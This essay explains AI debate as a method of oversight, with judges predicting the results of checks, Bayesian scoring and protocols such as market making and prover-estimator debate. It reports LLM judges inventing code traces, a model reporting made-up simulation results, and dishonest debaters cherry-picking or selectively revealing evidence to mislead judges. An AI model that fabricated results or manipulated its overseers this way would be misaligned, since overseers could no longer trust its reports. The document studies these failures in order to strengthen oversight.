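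The gpt-oss judge did the opposite on another problem. The proposer's program printed 4 for an input of 0, where the correct answer was 1. The critic pointed to this case, although it wrongly said that the program printed 0. The judge responded with a table in which the program had a special rule for 0 and printed 1, but the program contained no such rule. The judge approved the program with 99% confidence.

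### Would a required prediction make a judge check?

The prediction step might help, but this is an untested inference. A judge can summarise an argument about an input of 0 without looking at the program, but it has to trace the code or guess to predict what the program will print. The executor then shows whether the prediction was right. The gpt-oss judge would presumably have predicted 1 and then seen the executor return 4.

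The critic's prediction of 0 would also have been wrong. A judge that sided with whoever predicted the result would have learned nothing from this check, even though the check proves the program wrong. This is another reason for the debaters to agree beforehand on what each result means. In this case, they would agree that any result except 1 counts against the program.

Some evidence also suggests that telling a judge to check doesn't reliably work. The judges were told to trace the code themselves, but the gpt-oss judge did its own checking in only 31% of its correct debate verdicts. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* includes a test of simpler instructions, which left out four passages demanding scepticism and independent checks. With the simpler instructions, the Qwen3.5-35B judge improved by 8 points in consultancy and changed little in debate. The gpt-oss judge got 5.5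 points worse in debate, possibly in part because it more often failed to give its verdict in the required format.

The demand for a failing input may even have encouraged judges to invent one. In one debate, the program was correct and both debaters had described it accurately, but the Qwen judge rejected it because of a supposed bug that the preceding line of code would have prevented. The judge traced the same example twice and got two different outputs, both wrong. Requiring a prediction could lead to the same kind of invention, but the executor would then run the example and expose the bad trace before the verdict.

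A prediction can also fail because the check is faulty. In the same paper, an automated review of BigCodeBench, a widely used set of 1,140 programming tasks, flagged problems with 646 of them. One task asked for all the dates in a range, including both ends, so 1 to 10 January should have given ten dates, but the test required nine. A judge that rightly expected a correct program to pass this test would see it fail, and might wrongly conclude that its own reasoning was at fault.

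### AutoDiscovery: measuring a model's surprise

The closest working system to the prediction step has no debaters. AutoDiscovery searches datasets for surprising findings and uses changes in a language model's beliefs to decide where to look next. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, tested it on 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics. It handles each hypothesis as follows:

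1. The model plans an experiment on the data and states a hypothesis that predicts the outcome.
2. The system asks the model many times whether the hypothesis is true or false, without showing it any result. It asks GPT-4o 30 times and o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, 8 times.
3. The model writes code for the experiment, and the system runs it.
4. The system asks the same question the same number of times, now with the result in the prompt.
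5. It calculates the belief before and after the experiment, and counts a surprise if the belief has crossed 50%.

Suppose GPT-4o answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the experiment and 3 times out of 30 afterwards. The system adds one imaginary "true" and one imaginary "false" to the count so that the belief never reaches 0% or 100%. The first belief is 25/32, or 78%. For the second, the system pools all 60 answers and gets 28/62, or 45%. The belief has crossed 50%, so this counts as a surprise.

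Pooling gives the answers from before the experiment as much weight as the later ones, however strong the result. If all 30 answers changed from "true" to "false", the final belief would be 50%, which is far too cautious for a debate where a trusted calculation had just settled the question.

A test that Agarwal and colleagues added in February 2026 illustrates their reason for pooling. GPT-4o's answers initially indicated a 96% belief that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. After it was shown 25 facts supporting the claim and 25 contradicting it, its belief fell to 51%, which is close to having no opinion. Pooling gives about 74%, which is still a large drop, since evidence that favours neither side should, strictly, leave a belief unchanged.

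A judge like this could abandon a well-founded view after an uninformative check. Schweickart's students had the opposite problem, since seeing their own first estimates made them reject better figures. So it might make sense to hide a person's earlier probabilities during the final decision but show a model its own.

To validate AutoDiscovery, its team had people with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical subject rate 1,620 hypotheses, three people to each. Of the hypotheses that AutoDiscovery flagged as surprising, 67% also surprised the raters. When the search relied on asking the model directly whether it was surprised, 11% did. This supports recording a model's beliefs before the result appears instead of asking afterwards whether the result was unexpected. In a separate review of 175 experiments from one dataset, annotators judged that about 98% were valid tests of their hypotheses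 and that the code carried out about 98% of them faithfully.

AutoDiscovery doesn't show whether predicting first improves a model's conclusions. The second round of questions included the result but not the model's earlier answers, so the model couldn't compare the two. No one was choosing experiments to mislead the model, either.

The original system also starts afresh with every hypothesis. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini the 25 most similar earlier findings before asking for its first belief. Surprises fell by 37%, from about 85 to 53 per 200 hypotheses. Including all the earlier findings worked slightly less well. A developer could similarly show a judge its failed predictions from related debates, as a simple substitute for a student's memory.

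### Do models update as Bayes' rule requires?

Once a judge has made its predictions, Bayes' rule determines how much a result should change the judge's confidence in each debater. The judge multiplies its initial odds that a debater is right by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if that debater is right divided by its probability if the other is right. Suppose a judge gives the honest debater a 25% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 3, and gives the result an 80% chance if that debater is right and a 20% chance if not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 3, or a 57% chance.

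Recent models can do this arithmetic if they reason in writing first. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) invented classes of proteins, told models how probable each experimental result was for each class, and asked them to work out which class a sample belonged to. Without written reasoning, the models ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal reasoner did. With it, they came close to the exact answer, and most of their remaining errors were arithmetic mistakes.

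In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the right approach but could not run code, and it reported made-up results. With access to Python, it matched the ideal reasoner. A debate should therefore leave both the check and the final calculation to a program. The judge's harder task is to supply sensible probabilities, which the protein puzzles included.

Language models sometimes estimate probabilities very badly. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, Vitali and Banaji (2026) asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a man and a woman at a hospital, one a doctor and the other a nurse. They told the model that one of the two had performed surgery and asked for the probability that this person was the doctor. They also asked what percentage of doctors and of nurses perform surgery. In 99–100% of trials, the model's estimate for nurses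 was exactly 0%.

An estimate of 0% in the denominator makes the likelihood ratio infinite, so Bayes' rule requires certainty, whatever the model believed before. An estimate of 0% is close to the truth for nurses and surgery, but making such estimates would be dangerous in a debate. Suppose a judge says there is no chance of a slower benchmark if the dishonest debater is wrong about some change to the code. If another program then happens to slow down the run, the judge would have to accept the dishonest debater's answer with certainty, and no later evidence could change that.

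The order of the questions mattered too. When Claude estimated the percentages first, it was 100% sure who the doctor was in all 210 sessions, compared with a median answer of 95% when it estimated them last. GPT-4o also showed a large effect, and people showed a smaller one. So writing down a prediction can change a model's verdict, and an extreme prediction can make the verdict extreme. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that earlier researchers found a related problem in simple synthetic tests: reading its own guess shifted a model's beliefs on average, which should not happen because the guess contains no new evidence.

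A minimum probability would prevent infinite likelihood ratios. *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization* (Chlon, Khamis and colleagues, 2025) used one to score predictions, multiplying the model's probabilities by 0.99 and dividing the remaining 1% equally among the possible outcomes. With two outcomes, 0% becomes 0.5% and 60% becomes 59.9%, so the likelihood ratio is about 120. That would still move a judge from 10% to 93%, but later evidence could move the judge back. In a debate, the minimum should reflect how often checks go wrong, which may be more than 1%.

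Chlon and colleagues also found that two Qwen models predicted random strings of digits almost as well as Bayes' rule allows, but that their predictions changed when the same digits came in a different order. Averaging the predictions over several orders helped. An experimenter could do the same with statements that the debaters file simultaneously, but not with an objection and its reply, because their order affects their meaning.

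### Stated, sampled or read from the model

There are three main ways to get a probability from a judge. The experimenter can ask it for a number, ask it the same question many times and count how often it gives each answer, or read the probabilities it assigns to the next token, the unit of text a model produces at each step.

Stated probabilities are the easiest to obtain, and they work with any model and any list of results. However, models tend to choose round, confident numbers. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites earlier findings that stated confidence mostly falls between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of 5, and that the probabilities of competing answers often add up to more than 100%. A program can rescale them to add up to 100%, but that does not make them accurate.

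Sampling also works with any model, and AutoDiscovery's imaginary answers keep the estimate from reaching 0% or 100%. But a count measures how consistently a model gives an answer, which can differ from how probable the answer is. A judge that always makes the same mistake when tracing a program will give the same wrong prediction 30 times. A model asked whether a fair coin will land heads might say "yes" almost every time.

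Reading token probabilities takes only one run. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a method in which the model's answer begins with "0." and the experimenter reads the probability of each possible next digit. The digit 8 counts as 0.85, the midpoint of the range from 0.80 to 0.90. If the model assigns 70% to 8 and 30% to 6, its estimate is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.65 = 0.79. Many companies don't reveal these token probabilities, however, and *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) warns that they may be less reliable for recent reasoning models. One possible reason is that a model that has just written out its conclusion will be almost certain of the next token.

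Comparisons of the three methods have not produced a clear winner. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) describes studies that favoured each one, and finds that the choice of measurement can change which method looks better even when the answers are the same. Training may matter more than the method. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, training a model to state its confidence accurately improved the Brier score of its token probabilities from 0.312 to 0.228 on unfamiliar kinds of questions. The score before training was worse than the 0.25 the model would have got by answering 50% every time.

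The most practical option for a debate is probably to have the judge state a probability for each possible result, then average these over several separate runs. This lets the judge reason first and write the short explanation that the protocol asks for, and averaging should smooth out some of the round numbers. Within each run, the judge should give the probabilities of each result if one debater is right and if the other is, all together. When Filbry and colleagues asked for related forecasts in separate chats, the answers usually contradicted one another. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro contradicted itself in 10% of cases and Gemma-4-31B, an open model from Google, did so in one case out of 30.

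Repeating the prediction is affordable with a small judge but expensive with a large one. In the experiments by Elasky and colleagues, judging one answer without any arguments cost about $0.43 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.016 with Qwen3.5-35B. At those prices, ten predictions would add about $4.30 to a debate that cost about $1.55 with the Opus models, and about $0.16 to one that cost about $0.06 with the Qwen models.

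## How should the judge's predictions be recorded and scored?

As well as a prediction, the record needs to include how probable the judge thinks each result is if one debater is right, and how probable if the other is. A prediction such as "I think it will be faster" doesn't show how much the result should count. With the probabilities, a program can calculate how far the result should move the verdict and compare that with how far the judge actually moved.

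### What the judge writes down

For each check, the judge would record:

- a probability for each result on the caller's list (the plain prediction)
- the probability of each result if debater A is right, and again if debater B is right (the conditional predictions)
- a one-line reason
- the time
- the probability that each debater is right, before the check and after it

The recorded time of the prediction shows that it came before the result and how long the judge thought about it. The judge should give the plain prediction first because it captures their intuition. They may need to read what the debaters filed before giving the conditional predictions, since someone who knows little about software can't easily say what each side's view implies about a benchmark.

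With three possible results, this makes nine probabilities. Each set of three must add up to 1, so the judge needs to give only six, which is still a lot for someone with ten minutes to judge the whole debate. Using only two results, "faster" and "not faster", reduces this to three.

### A choice, a probability or a range?

Having the judge pick the most likely result is quicker than asking for a probability, but it loses too much information about the judge's confidence. A judge who thinks "not faster" is 51% likely and one who thinks it is 99% likely would make the same choice. If the program turns out to be faster, both are wrong, but only the second has a strong reason to distrust their intuition.

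A numerical range suits checks that measure something. The judge might be 80% sure that the program will run between 3% slower and 4% faster. But people tend to make their ranges too narrow, as the students who estimated abortion rates did. The score also has to discourage very wide ranges. A standard formula for an 80% range adds its width to ten times the distance by which the result falls outside it, and lower scores are better. If the program runs 12% faster, this judge scores 7 + 10 × 8 = 87, while a judge who predicted between 20% slower and 20% faster scores 40.

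The main problem with a range is that it doesn't give the probability of the observed result if one debater is right, or if the other is. It is simpler to divide the scale into a few bands, as the debaters did with their 5% line, and ask the judge for the probability of each.

### The benchmark, worked through

In the debate about the change to a company's code, debater A says the change speeds up the service, and debater B says it makes no real difference. Before the executor runs a benchmark, the judge gives A a 0.20 chance of being right.

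| Result | Probability if A is right | Probability if B is right | Implied plain prediction | A's chance of being right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 5% faster | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| In between | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| At least 5% slower | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

The judge supplies the two columns of conditional predictions, and the rest is calculated. The result can be "faster" either because A is right and the benchmark is accurate (0.20 × 0.90 = 0.18) or because B is right and the benchmark is misleading (0.80 × 0.10 = 0.08), so the total probability of "faster" is 0.26.

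If "faster" appears, the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.10 = 9. The odds on A start at 1 to 4 and become 9 to 4, which is a probability of 0.69. If either other result appears, the probability of A falls to 0.02 / 0.74, or about 0.03.

The judge's expected verdict after the check equals its verdict before the check. The judge expects to reach 0.69 with probability 0.26 and 0.03 with probability 0.74, so its expected verdict is 0.26 × 0.69 + 0.74 × 0.03 ≈ 0.20, the same as its current one. This is always true of consistent probabilities. A judge who expects a check to make it more confident in A on average should already be more confident in A.

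This is a useful test before the check is run. Suppose the judge says, "I'll go to 0.69 if it's faster, but if it isn't, I'll stay at 0.20, because one benchmark doesn't prove much." The average is now 0.33. The judge is planning to count a success for A and ignore a failure, and a program could flag this.

### Surprise is not evidence

In the earlier example of the misleading benchmark, both debaters expected it to show an improvement. Suppose the judge reads their filings and gives "faster" a probability of 0.95 if A is right and 0.90 if B is right. The likelihood ratio is only 1.06, so a result of "faster" raises the probability that A is right from 0.20 to about 0.21.

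The judge may still be surprised by the result if their plain prediction, made before reading the filings, gave "faster" a probability of 0.10. They have then learned that their intuition about this benchmark was poor, but almost nothing about who is right, because the result was about equally likely whichever side was right.

Conversely, an unsurprising result can shift the odds. If a result has a probability of 0.99 when A is right and 0.50 when B is right, a judge who favours A will hardly be surprised by it, but should still nearly double the odds on A.

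### When the judge's numbers disagree

The plain prediction should be an average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each debater is to be right, so it has to lie between them. The astonished judge's conditional predictions were 0.95 and 0.90, so its plain prediction should have fallen between those numbers whatever it believed about who was right. Given how likely it thought each debater was to be right, the prediction should have been 0.91, but the judge gave 0.10.

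The most likely explanation is that the judge based the plain prediction on intuition and the others on the debaters' explanations. The judge may also have misunderstood the check, or may privately think both debaters are wrong about it.

Sometimes the judge's predictions are consistent with each other but not with the verdict. Suppose the judge says A has a 0.20 chance of being right, and gives "faster" a probability of 0.90 if A is right, 0.10 if B is right, and 0.50 overall. Those three predictions fit together only if A has an even chance of being right. The judge may find A more convincing than they have admitted, or may have written 0.50 to mean "I don't know".

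A program should show the judge the mismatch before the result appears and let them choose which number to change. It should also keep the original plain prediction. Forcing the judge to enter 0.91 would erase the failed intuition that the prediction step is meant to reveal.

### Two ways to score a prediction

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives people the best expected score when they state what they really believe. The two most common are the logarithmic score and the Brier score.

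The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the judge gave to what happened. With base 2, the units are bits, and the best possible score is 0. If the judge gave "faster" a probability of 0.26 and it happened, the score is log₂ 0.26 = −1.94. The Brier score, where lower is better, is (1 − 0.26)² = 0.55. An uninformed answer of 0.50 would have done better on both, scoring −1 and 0.25.

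That doesn't mean the judge should have said 0.50. The table shows the judge's average scores for different stated probabilities of "faster" when the judge believes the probability is 0.26. The last column uses an improper rule, which pays one dollar times the probability the judge stated for the actual outcome.

| Probability stated | Logarithmic score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) | Improper payment |
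|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | minus infinity | 0.26 | $0.74 |
| 0.10 | −0.98 | 0.22 | $0.69 |
| 0.26 | −0.83 | 0.19 | $0.62 |
| 0.50 | −1.00 | 0.25 | $0.50 |

Under the logarithmic and Brier scores, the judge gets the best expected score by reporting honestly, while the improper rule gives the highest expected score for false certainty. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* proves this for the logarithmic score by showing that the expected loss from misstating a belief is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the distance between the stated and true beliefs that is never negative.

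In practice, the Brier and logarithmic scores differ mainly in how they treat extreme mistakes. A judge who assigns a probability of 0 to an event that then happens gets an infinitely bad logarithmic score, but a Brier score of only 1. The Brier score is therefore safer to average, though the logarithmic score is better at discouraging certainty. With language models, the logarithmic score would need the minimum probability described earlier.

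### Four measures to keep apart

| Measure | What it describes | In the benchmark example, after "faster" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of prediction | How good the judge's predictions are over many checks | −1.94 bits, or a Brier score of 0.55, on this one |
| Surprise | How improbable the judge had said this result was | 1.94 bits |
| Likelihood ratio | How strongly the result favours one debater | 9 in favour of A |
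| Fit of the revision | Whether the judge moved as far as their own numbers require | They should reach 0.69 |

For a single prediction, surprise is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed. Surprise is used to describe one result, whereas accuracy means little until it is averaged over many checks, because even an excellent forecaster will sometimes see a result they rightly thought unlikely.

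To measure the fit, an experimenter can calculate the likelihood ratio implied by the judge's change in probability. If the judge moves from 0.20 to only 0.40, the odds on A go from 1:4 to 2:3, which is the right change for a likelihood ratio of about 2.7, not 9. A judge who moves from 0.20 to 0.90 has treated the evidence as having a likelihood ratio of 36.

The judge may have a good reason to depart from the conditional predictions. The debaters explain the result before the judge revises the verdict, and one of them may have pointed out a real flaw in the benchmark. Asking the judge for an extra probability immediately after the result would separate the effect of the check from the effect of the explanations. A judge who follows the conditional predictions perfectly may still update badly if those predictions were bad.

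### Can we trust judges' probabilities?

These calculations assume that judges are calibrated, meaning that a judge who says 90% is right about 90% of the time. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* has the most detailed evidence on this from debates between people. Its judges, who had not read the science-fiction story being debated, updated their probabilities after every round.

Judges' final probabilities were off by an average of 11 percentage points in debates between people, and by 17 points when one person acted as a consultant. Judges in these debates tended to be underconfident when their probabilities were below 90% and overconfident when they were above it. When they were at least 95% sure, they were right 88% of the time. A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, but odds of about 7 to 1 would have been justified.

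Arguments don't always improve calibration. In the GPT-3.5 experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the average Brier score was worse with arguments (0.376) than without them (0.329). *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that calibration varied less among its 21 human judges in debates than in consultancies.

The prediction step would produce a lot of data about each judge. In real use, nobody can score the judge's verdict, because nobody knows the right answer to the debated question, but the executor reveals the result of every check within minutes. If predictions a judge makes with 95% confidence come true only 88% of the time, the developer could adjust later predictions accordingly. The same correction may not work for the judge's verdicts, because forecasting a benchmark and weighing an argument are different skills.

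### Should judges be paid for good predictions?

For a language model, payment means a reward in training. For people it means money or status, and debate experiments have tried both.

The judges in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* competed on a leaderboard but received the same hourly wage whatever their score. The score was the base-2 logarithm of the final probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 each time they chose to continue the debate. The screen showed them what they would score if each answer turned out to be right. A judge who gave each answer 50% at the start and stopped there would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people, and between −1.16 and −1.24 in human consultancies, GPT-4 debates and GPT-4 consultancies.

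The 0.05 penalty was meant to stop judges from continuing when they expected to learn little, but in a quarter of the debates that ended with the wrong verdict, the judge had stopped after one round. The team suspects that judges treated their own time and effort as an additional penalty.

A similar penalty could help a judge decide whether a check is worth running. By the judge's own numbers, the first benchmark would improve the expected score by 0.36 bits, which easily justifies a penalty of 0.05. The benchmark that both debaters expected to succeed would improve it by only 0.004 bits, so the judge could decline to run it. For comparison, a round of debate between people improved judges' scores by an average of 0.09 bits.

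In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid judges according to their confidence and whether they were right. The 16 judges moved a slider to one of seven positions, from certain of one answer to certain of the other, with "abstain" in the middle. If fully confident, they earned $0.60 for being right and lost $0.60 for being wrong. They earned $0.15 for abstaining. A judge who wanted to earn the most would abstain unless at least about 60% sure.

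The judges were more confident than the team had expected. In a survey, several said they avoided abstaining because they didn't like to seem indecisive or thought the point was to pick an answer. The team then changed the payments so that abstaining paid best when a judge was less than 75% confident, and told judges that knowing when to abstain was a key part of the task. Among judges who had read the first arguments, abstentions rose from 6.8% to 26.1%, but judges who chose an answer were not significantly more accurate than before.

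Incentives and instructions can change what judges record without improving their judgment. Neither study compared scored judges with unscored ones, so we don't know how much either scheme helped.

There is a good case for scoring predictions about checks. Scoring gives the judge a reason to think before answering, the feedback is fast, and the judge can't make a prediction come true by influencing the executor's result.

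A judge who has any say over which checks to run could improve their score by choosing ones with obvious results. Rewarding the plain prediction also does nothing to improve the conditional ones. A judge who gives "faster" 0.26 whichever debater is right gets the same score as one who gives it 0.90 if one debater is right and 0.10 if the other is, but will learn nothing from the result about who is right. Experimenters can score the conditional prediction for the debater who was right, but only on practice questions with known answers.

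A sensible compromise would be to give judges feedback on their predictions but reward them mostly for their final verdicts on practice questions. Human judges could get a flat wage and a leaderboard. A language model could learn from the practice questions and then judge real debates without further rewards.

### Why debaters shouldn't earn rewards for surprise

Surprising results can reveal the judge's mistaken intuitions, but rewarding debaters for surprise would also encourage them to call checks with random results, which are the easiest way to surprise someone. Suppose a debater asks for the last three digits of a program's running time in microseconds. If each of the 1,000 possibilities is equally likely, any result carries about 10 bits of surprise. The benchmark that came out "faster" carried 1.94 bits and moved the verdict from 0.20 to 0.69. The digits would score about five times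 as high without changing the verdict.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen, in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, describe the same problem in peer prediction, which evaluates experts by how well they predict one another's answers. If experts earn rewards both for predicting others and for being hard to predict, their best strategy is to predict honestly but answer the actual question at random.

Rewarding debaters for how much a check improves the judge's expected score avoids the problem with random digits but creates another. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2026) give an example in *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets*. A judge thinks an event has a probability of 0.1. One fact would raise this to 0.4, and a second, which puts the first in context, would bring it back down to 0.2. A seller of information who knows both facts earns more by revealing only the first.

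After hearing only the first fact, the judge moves their forecast from 0.1 to 0.4 and expects this to improve their logarithmic score by 0.45 bits on average. But the event's probability given both facts is 0.2, so the move actually worsens their expected score by about 0.07 bits. The judge would be rewarding the seller for making their forecast worse. A debater could earn a reward in the same way by calling a benchmark and leaving out that it repeats its requests.

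Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose delaying the reward until other copies of the AI have had a chance to add information, then valuing each contribution based on everything the judge has heard. Another copy could then earn a reward for supplying the missing context.

This doesn't always work. Suppose a fact correctly favours an option, but a misleading reply can easily undermine it, and defending it would take more effort than it is worth. The AI will then leave the fact out. An honest debater might likewise avoid a good check that is easy to attack and slow to defend.

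The simplest way to handle the prediction step is to reward debaters only for the judge's final verdict, given after both have explained the check's result. Debaters would then have no separate reason to try to surprise the judge, though a dishonest debater could still use surprise to persuade.

### Market making: predicting what the judge will think

Hubinger (2020), in *AI safety via market making*, suggests training two models together. One predicts what a person will believe about a question after hearing all the arguments. The other produces an argument to move the person's belief as far as possible from that prediction. The first model then makes a new prediction, and the two repeat these steps until the prediction stops changing. The developer keeps only the predicting model.

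The name comes from an analogy with prediction markets. The first model sets a price, and the second is like a trader who can profit whenever an argument would change that price. If the price is stable, no single remaining argument should change the person's view very much.

Here the reward is for changing a prediction, so the arguing model must maximize only the reward for its next argument. If it earns a point for every percentage point of movement, moving the prediction from 20% to 80% at once earns 60 points, while moving it to 80%, back to 30% and up to 80% again earns 160. A model that planned ahead would release its evidence in whatever order caused the most movement. Hubinger argues that it should be easier to train a model not to plan beyond one step than to stop it from planning beyond a whole debate.

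Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues (2025), in *From Competition to Coordination*, tried a simplified version with existing language models. One copy of a model gave an answer and a probability, and another argued for the largest possible change. The exchange ended after ten answers, or earlier if the probabilities for three in a row were within 20 percentage points of one another. On five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics, the final answers of Alibaba's Qwen models were on average 6 to 10 points more accurate than their first answers. For the GPT and Llama models, the average change ranged from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 5.

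These results provide little evidence about whether the incentives work. Gho and colleagues prompted the models to play their roles instead of training them with the rewards, and did not test deliberately deceptive traders. Some of the gain may also have come from giving the model several chances to answer.

### Prover-estimator debate: predicting which claims are true

In prover-estimator debate, one of the debaters gives the probabilities. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* presents the protocol as a way to handle arguments that both sides know are wrong but in which neither can find the mistake.

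Suppose Alice claims that a huge number is prime. A quick test shows that it isn't, but finding its factors might take too long. Alice divides the possible factors into ten ranges and says that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that she must be wrong about at least one range, but not which. If he has to choose one to challenge, he will probably pick one that has no factor.

Under the new rules, Bob can say that each of Alice's ten claims has a 90% chance of being true and that exactly one of them is false, so he doesn't have to choose. Alice then picks a claim and says whether his probability for it is too high, too low or about right. If she can't find the mistake either, she can't expect to gain much from doing this.

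Bob has to give a probability for every combination of true and false claims, because separate probabilities don't show how the claims depend on each other. For example, if Bob gives each of ten claims a 90% chance, treating them as independent implies a 35% chance that all ten are true, even if he knows they can't all be. Ten claims have 1,024 combinations, so the method is practical only when Alice makes a few claims at a time.

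The rewards depend on whether Bob's probabilities are consistent. Suppose he gives a claim a 70% chance of being true. Alice says this is too low and splits the claim into smaller ones. If his probabilities for those imply 90% for the original claim, Alice gains 0.20 on average, multiplied by a factor that grows each round. If she had said "too high", she would have lost that amount. In the last round, human judgment replaces Bob's estimates. The scheme resembles the test of whether a judge's plain and conditional predictions agree, except that an opponent has an incentive to find the inconsistency.

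The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in its main theorem. The earlier definition of a stable argument (one that doesn't depend on small changes in probabilities) used each claim's probability given the others, while the new one uses each claim's overall probability. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) summarised the earlier version in *Prover-Estimator Debate*. In a comment on that summary, Beth Barnes pointed out that the stability requirement rules out arguments that need every step to be right, such as long proofs.

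The prediction step has a similar problem with claims that depend on one another. Suppose a judge runs two benchmarks, and each result has a likelihood ratio of 9. Multiplying the ratios gives 81, which would raise A's chance from 0.20 to 0.95. But if both benchmarks repeat their requests in the same way, the second result adds almost nothing, and the judge should stay near 0.69, the probability after the first result. The judge's conditional predictions for a second check should therefore take the first result into account.

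The proposals also differ in what finally settles a prediction:

| | Who gives the probabilities | What they are about | What settles them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human debates about stories | The judge | Which answer is right | An answer key |
| Market making | A model | What a person will finally believe | That person's final belief |
| Prover-estimator debate | One of the debaters | Which smaller claims are true | The debater's later estimates, then human judgment |
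| The prediction step | The judge | The result of a check | The executor |

This matters most when people are consistently wrong. A market-making model that perfectly predicts a biased person will reproduce the bias. When a commenter asked Brown-Cohen and Irving what systematic human bias would do to their protocol, Irving replied that it was a big issue that needed more work.

The executor's result doesn't depend on what anyone believes, but how far it moves the judge depends on the judge's conditional predictions. If the judge wrongly thinks that "faster" is nine times as likely if A is right as if A is wrong, they will move too far towards A even when the executor reports "faster" correctly.

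## Can a dishonest debater use checks to mislead?

A trusted executor stops debaters from inventing results. But a dishonest debater can still choose a favorable check out of many, write one that is bound to succeed, or give a false explanation of the result. There are partial remedies for most of these tricks.

### One success out of twenty

Suppose debater A says that a new spam filter beats the old one, and debater B says it doesn't. A asks the executor to compare them on a particular batch of emails, and the new filter wins clearly. On a batch picked at random, the new filter has a 0.30 chance of winning clearly if A is right and a 0.05 chance if A is wrong. The likelihood ratio is 0.30 / 0.05 = 6, so a judge who gave A a 0.20 chance of being right should raise it to 0.60.

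But suppose A had privately tried 20 batches and called for one where the new filter won. The judge has then learned only that at least one of the 20 batches gave a clear win. If A is right, each batch has a 0.70 chance of not giving a clear win, so the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.70²⁰, or about 0.9992. If A is wrong, the probability is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 0.64. The likelihood ratio is 0.9992 / 0.64 ≈ 1.6, so the judge should raise the probability that A is right only from 0.20 to 0.28.

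| Batches A tried | Chance of a clear win to show if A is right | Chance if A is wrong | Likelihood ratio | A judge at 0.20 should move to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 6.0 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 3.7 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.40 | 2.4 | 0.38 |
| 20 | 0.999 | 0.64 | 1.6 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.1 | 0.21 |

The judge seldom knows how many batches A tried, and suspicion alone causes most of the loss in the evidence's weight. If the judge thinks A is equally likely to have tried one batch or 20, the two chances average 0.65 and 0.35, a ratio of 1.9. An honest debater who picked a single batch fairly would get no more credit than this.

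Searching for a favorable result does no harm when a debater whose claim was false could not have found one. For example, a debater who says that a program has a bug may try a million inputs to find one that fails, because a correct program has no failing input. So the judge should consider how easily a search could have produced the result if the debater's claim was false.

### Three remedies for selection

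The simplest remedy is to pick the batch at random. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* analyses a protocol that includes a way to do this without trusting either debater. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's, and a program adds the two and drops the whole-number part. For example, 0.62 and 0.81 give 0.43, which could stand for batch 43 out of 100. The result is random as long as at least one of the two numbers is. With the batch chosen this way, the likelihood ratio goes back to 6.

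Someone still has to decide which 100 batches are in the pool, and A might propose a month that suits the new filter. A random draw is also likely to miss rare failures, such as the single conflict in the conference schedule. Random inputs are therefore better for testing claims about what usually happens than claims about what always happens, which are better tested with chosen inputs.

Another remedy is to make A disclose every run, which can turn evidence for A into evidence against A. A should expect about six clear wins in 20 batches if A is right and one if A is wrong. Exactly one win in 20 has a likelihood ratio of 6 × (0.70 / 0.95)¹⁹, or about 0.018, which is about 55 to 1 against A.

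But a log records only the runs that took place on the developer's computers. A capable model may be able to tell by reading the emails which batch the new filter will do well on. It can then pick that batch on its first attempt and truthfully declare a single run.

The third remedy is to let the opponent choose the check, but B has the same temptation. Even if A is right, 70% of batches don't give A a clear win, so B can nearly always find such a batch. B would help the judge more by asking for a random batch or for A's full log.

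An opponent who also chooses evidence can still limit the harm from selective evidence, as a version of the 2018 pixel game shows. In *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, the judge was a small image classifier that saw only four of a picture's 36 cells and had trained on cells picked at random. A consultant named what the picture showed, then revealed four cells to support that answer. Its skill at choosing cells was varied from random to perfect. The better it chose, the less often its answer was right, and accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points across all six sets of images. When an opponent picked half of the cells and both sides chose perfectly, accuracy ranged from 4.0 points below to 1.8 points above its level with random cells.

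Training the judge on chosen evidence worked at least as well as adding an opponent. On handwritten digits, the judge trained on random cells recognised 60.6% of pictures from four random cells, while a judge trained on the consultant's selections recognised 95.8% from those selections. Once judges had learned how the consultant picked cells, adding an opponent brought no meaningful improvement. Pictures may be an easy case, though, because a few random cells already reveal a lot. The experimenters point out that random lines from a book would rarely answer a question about it.

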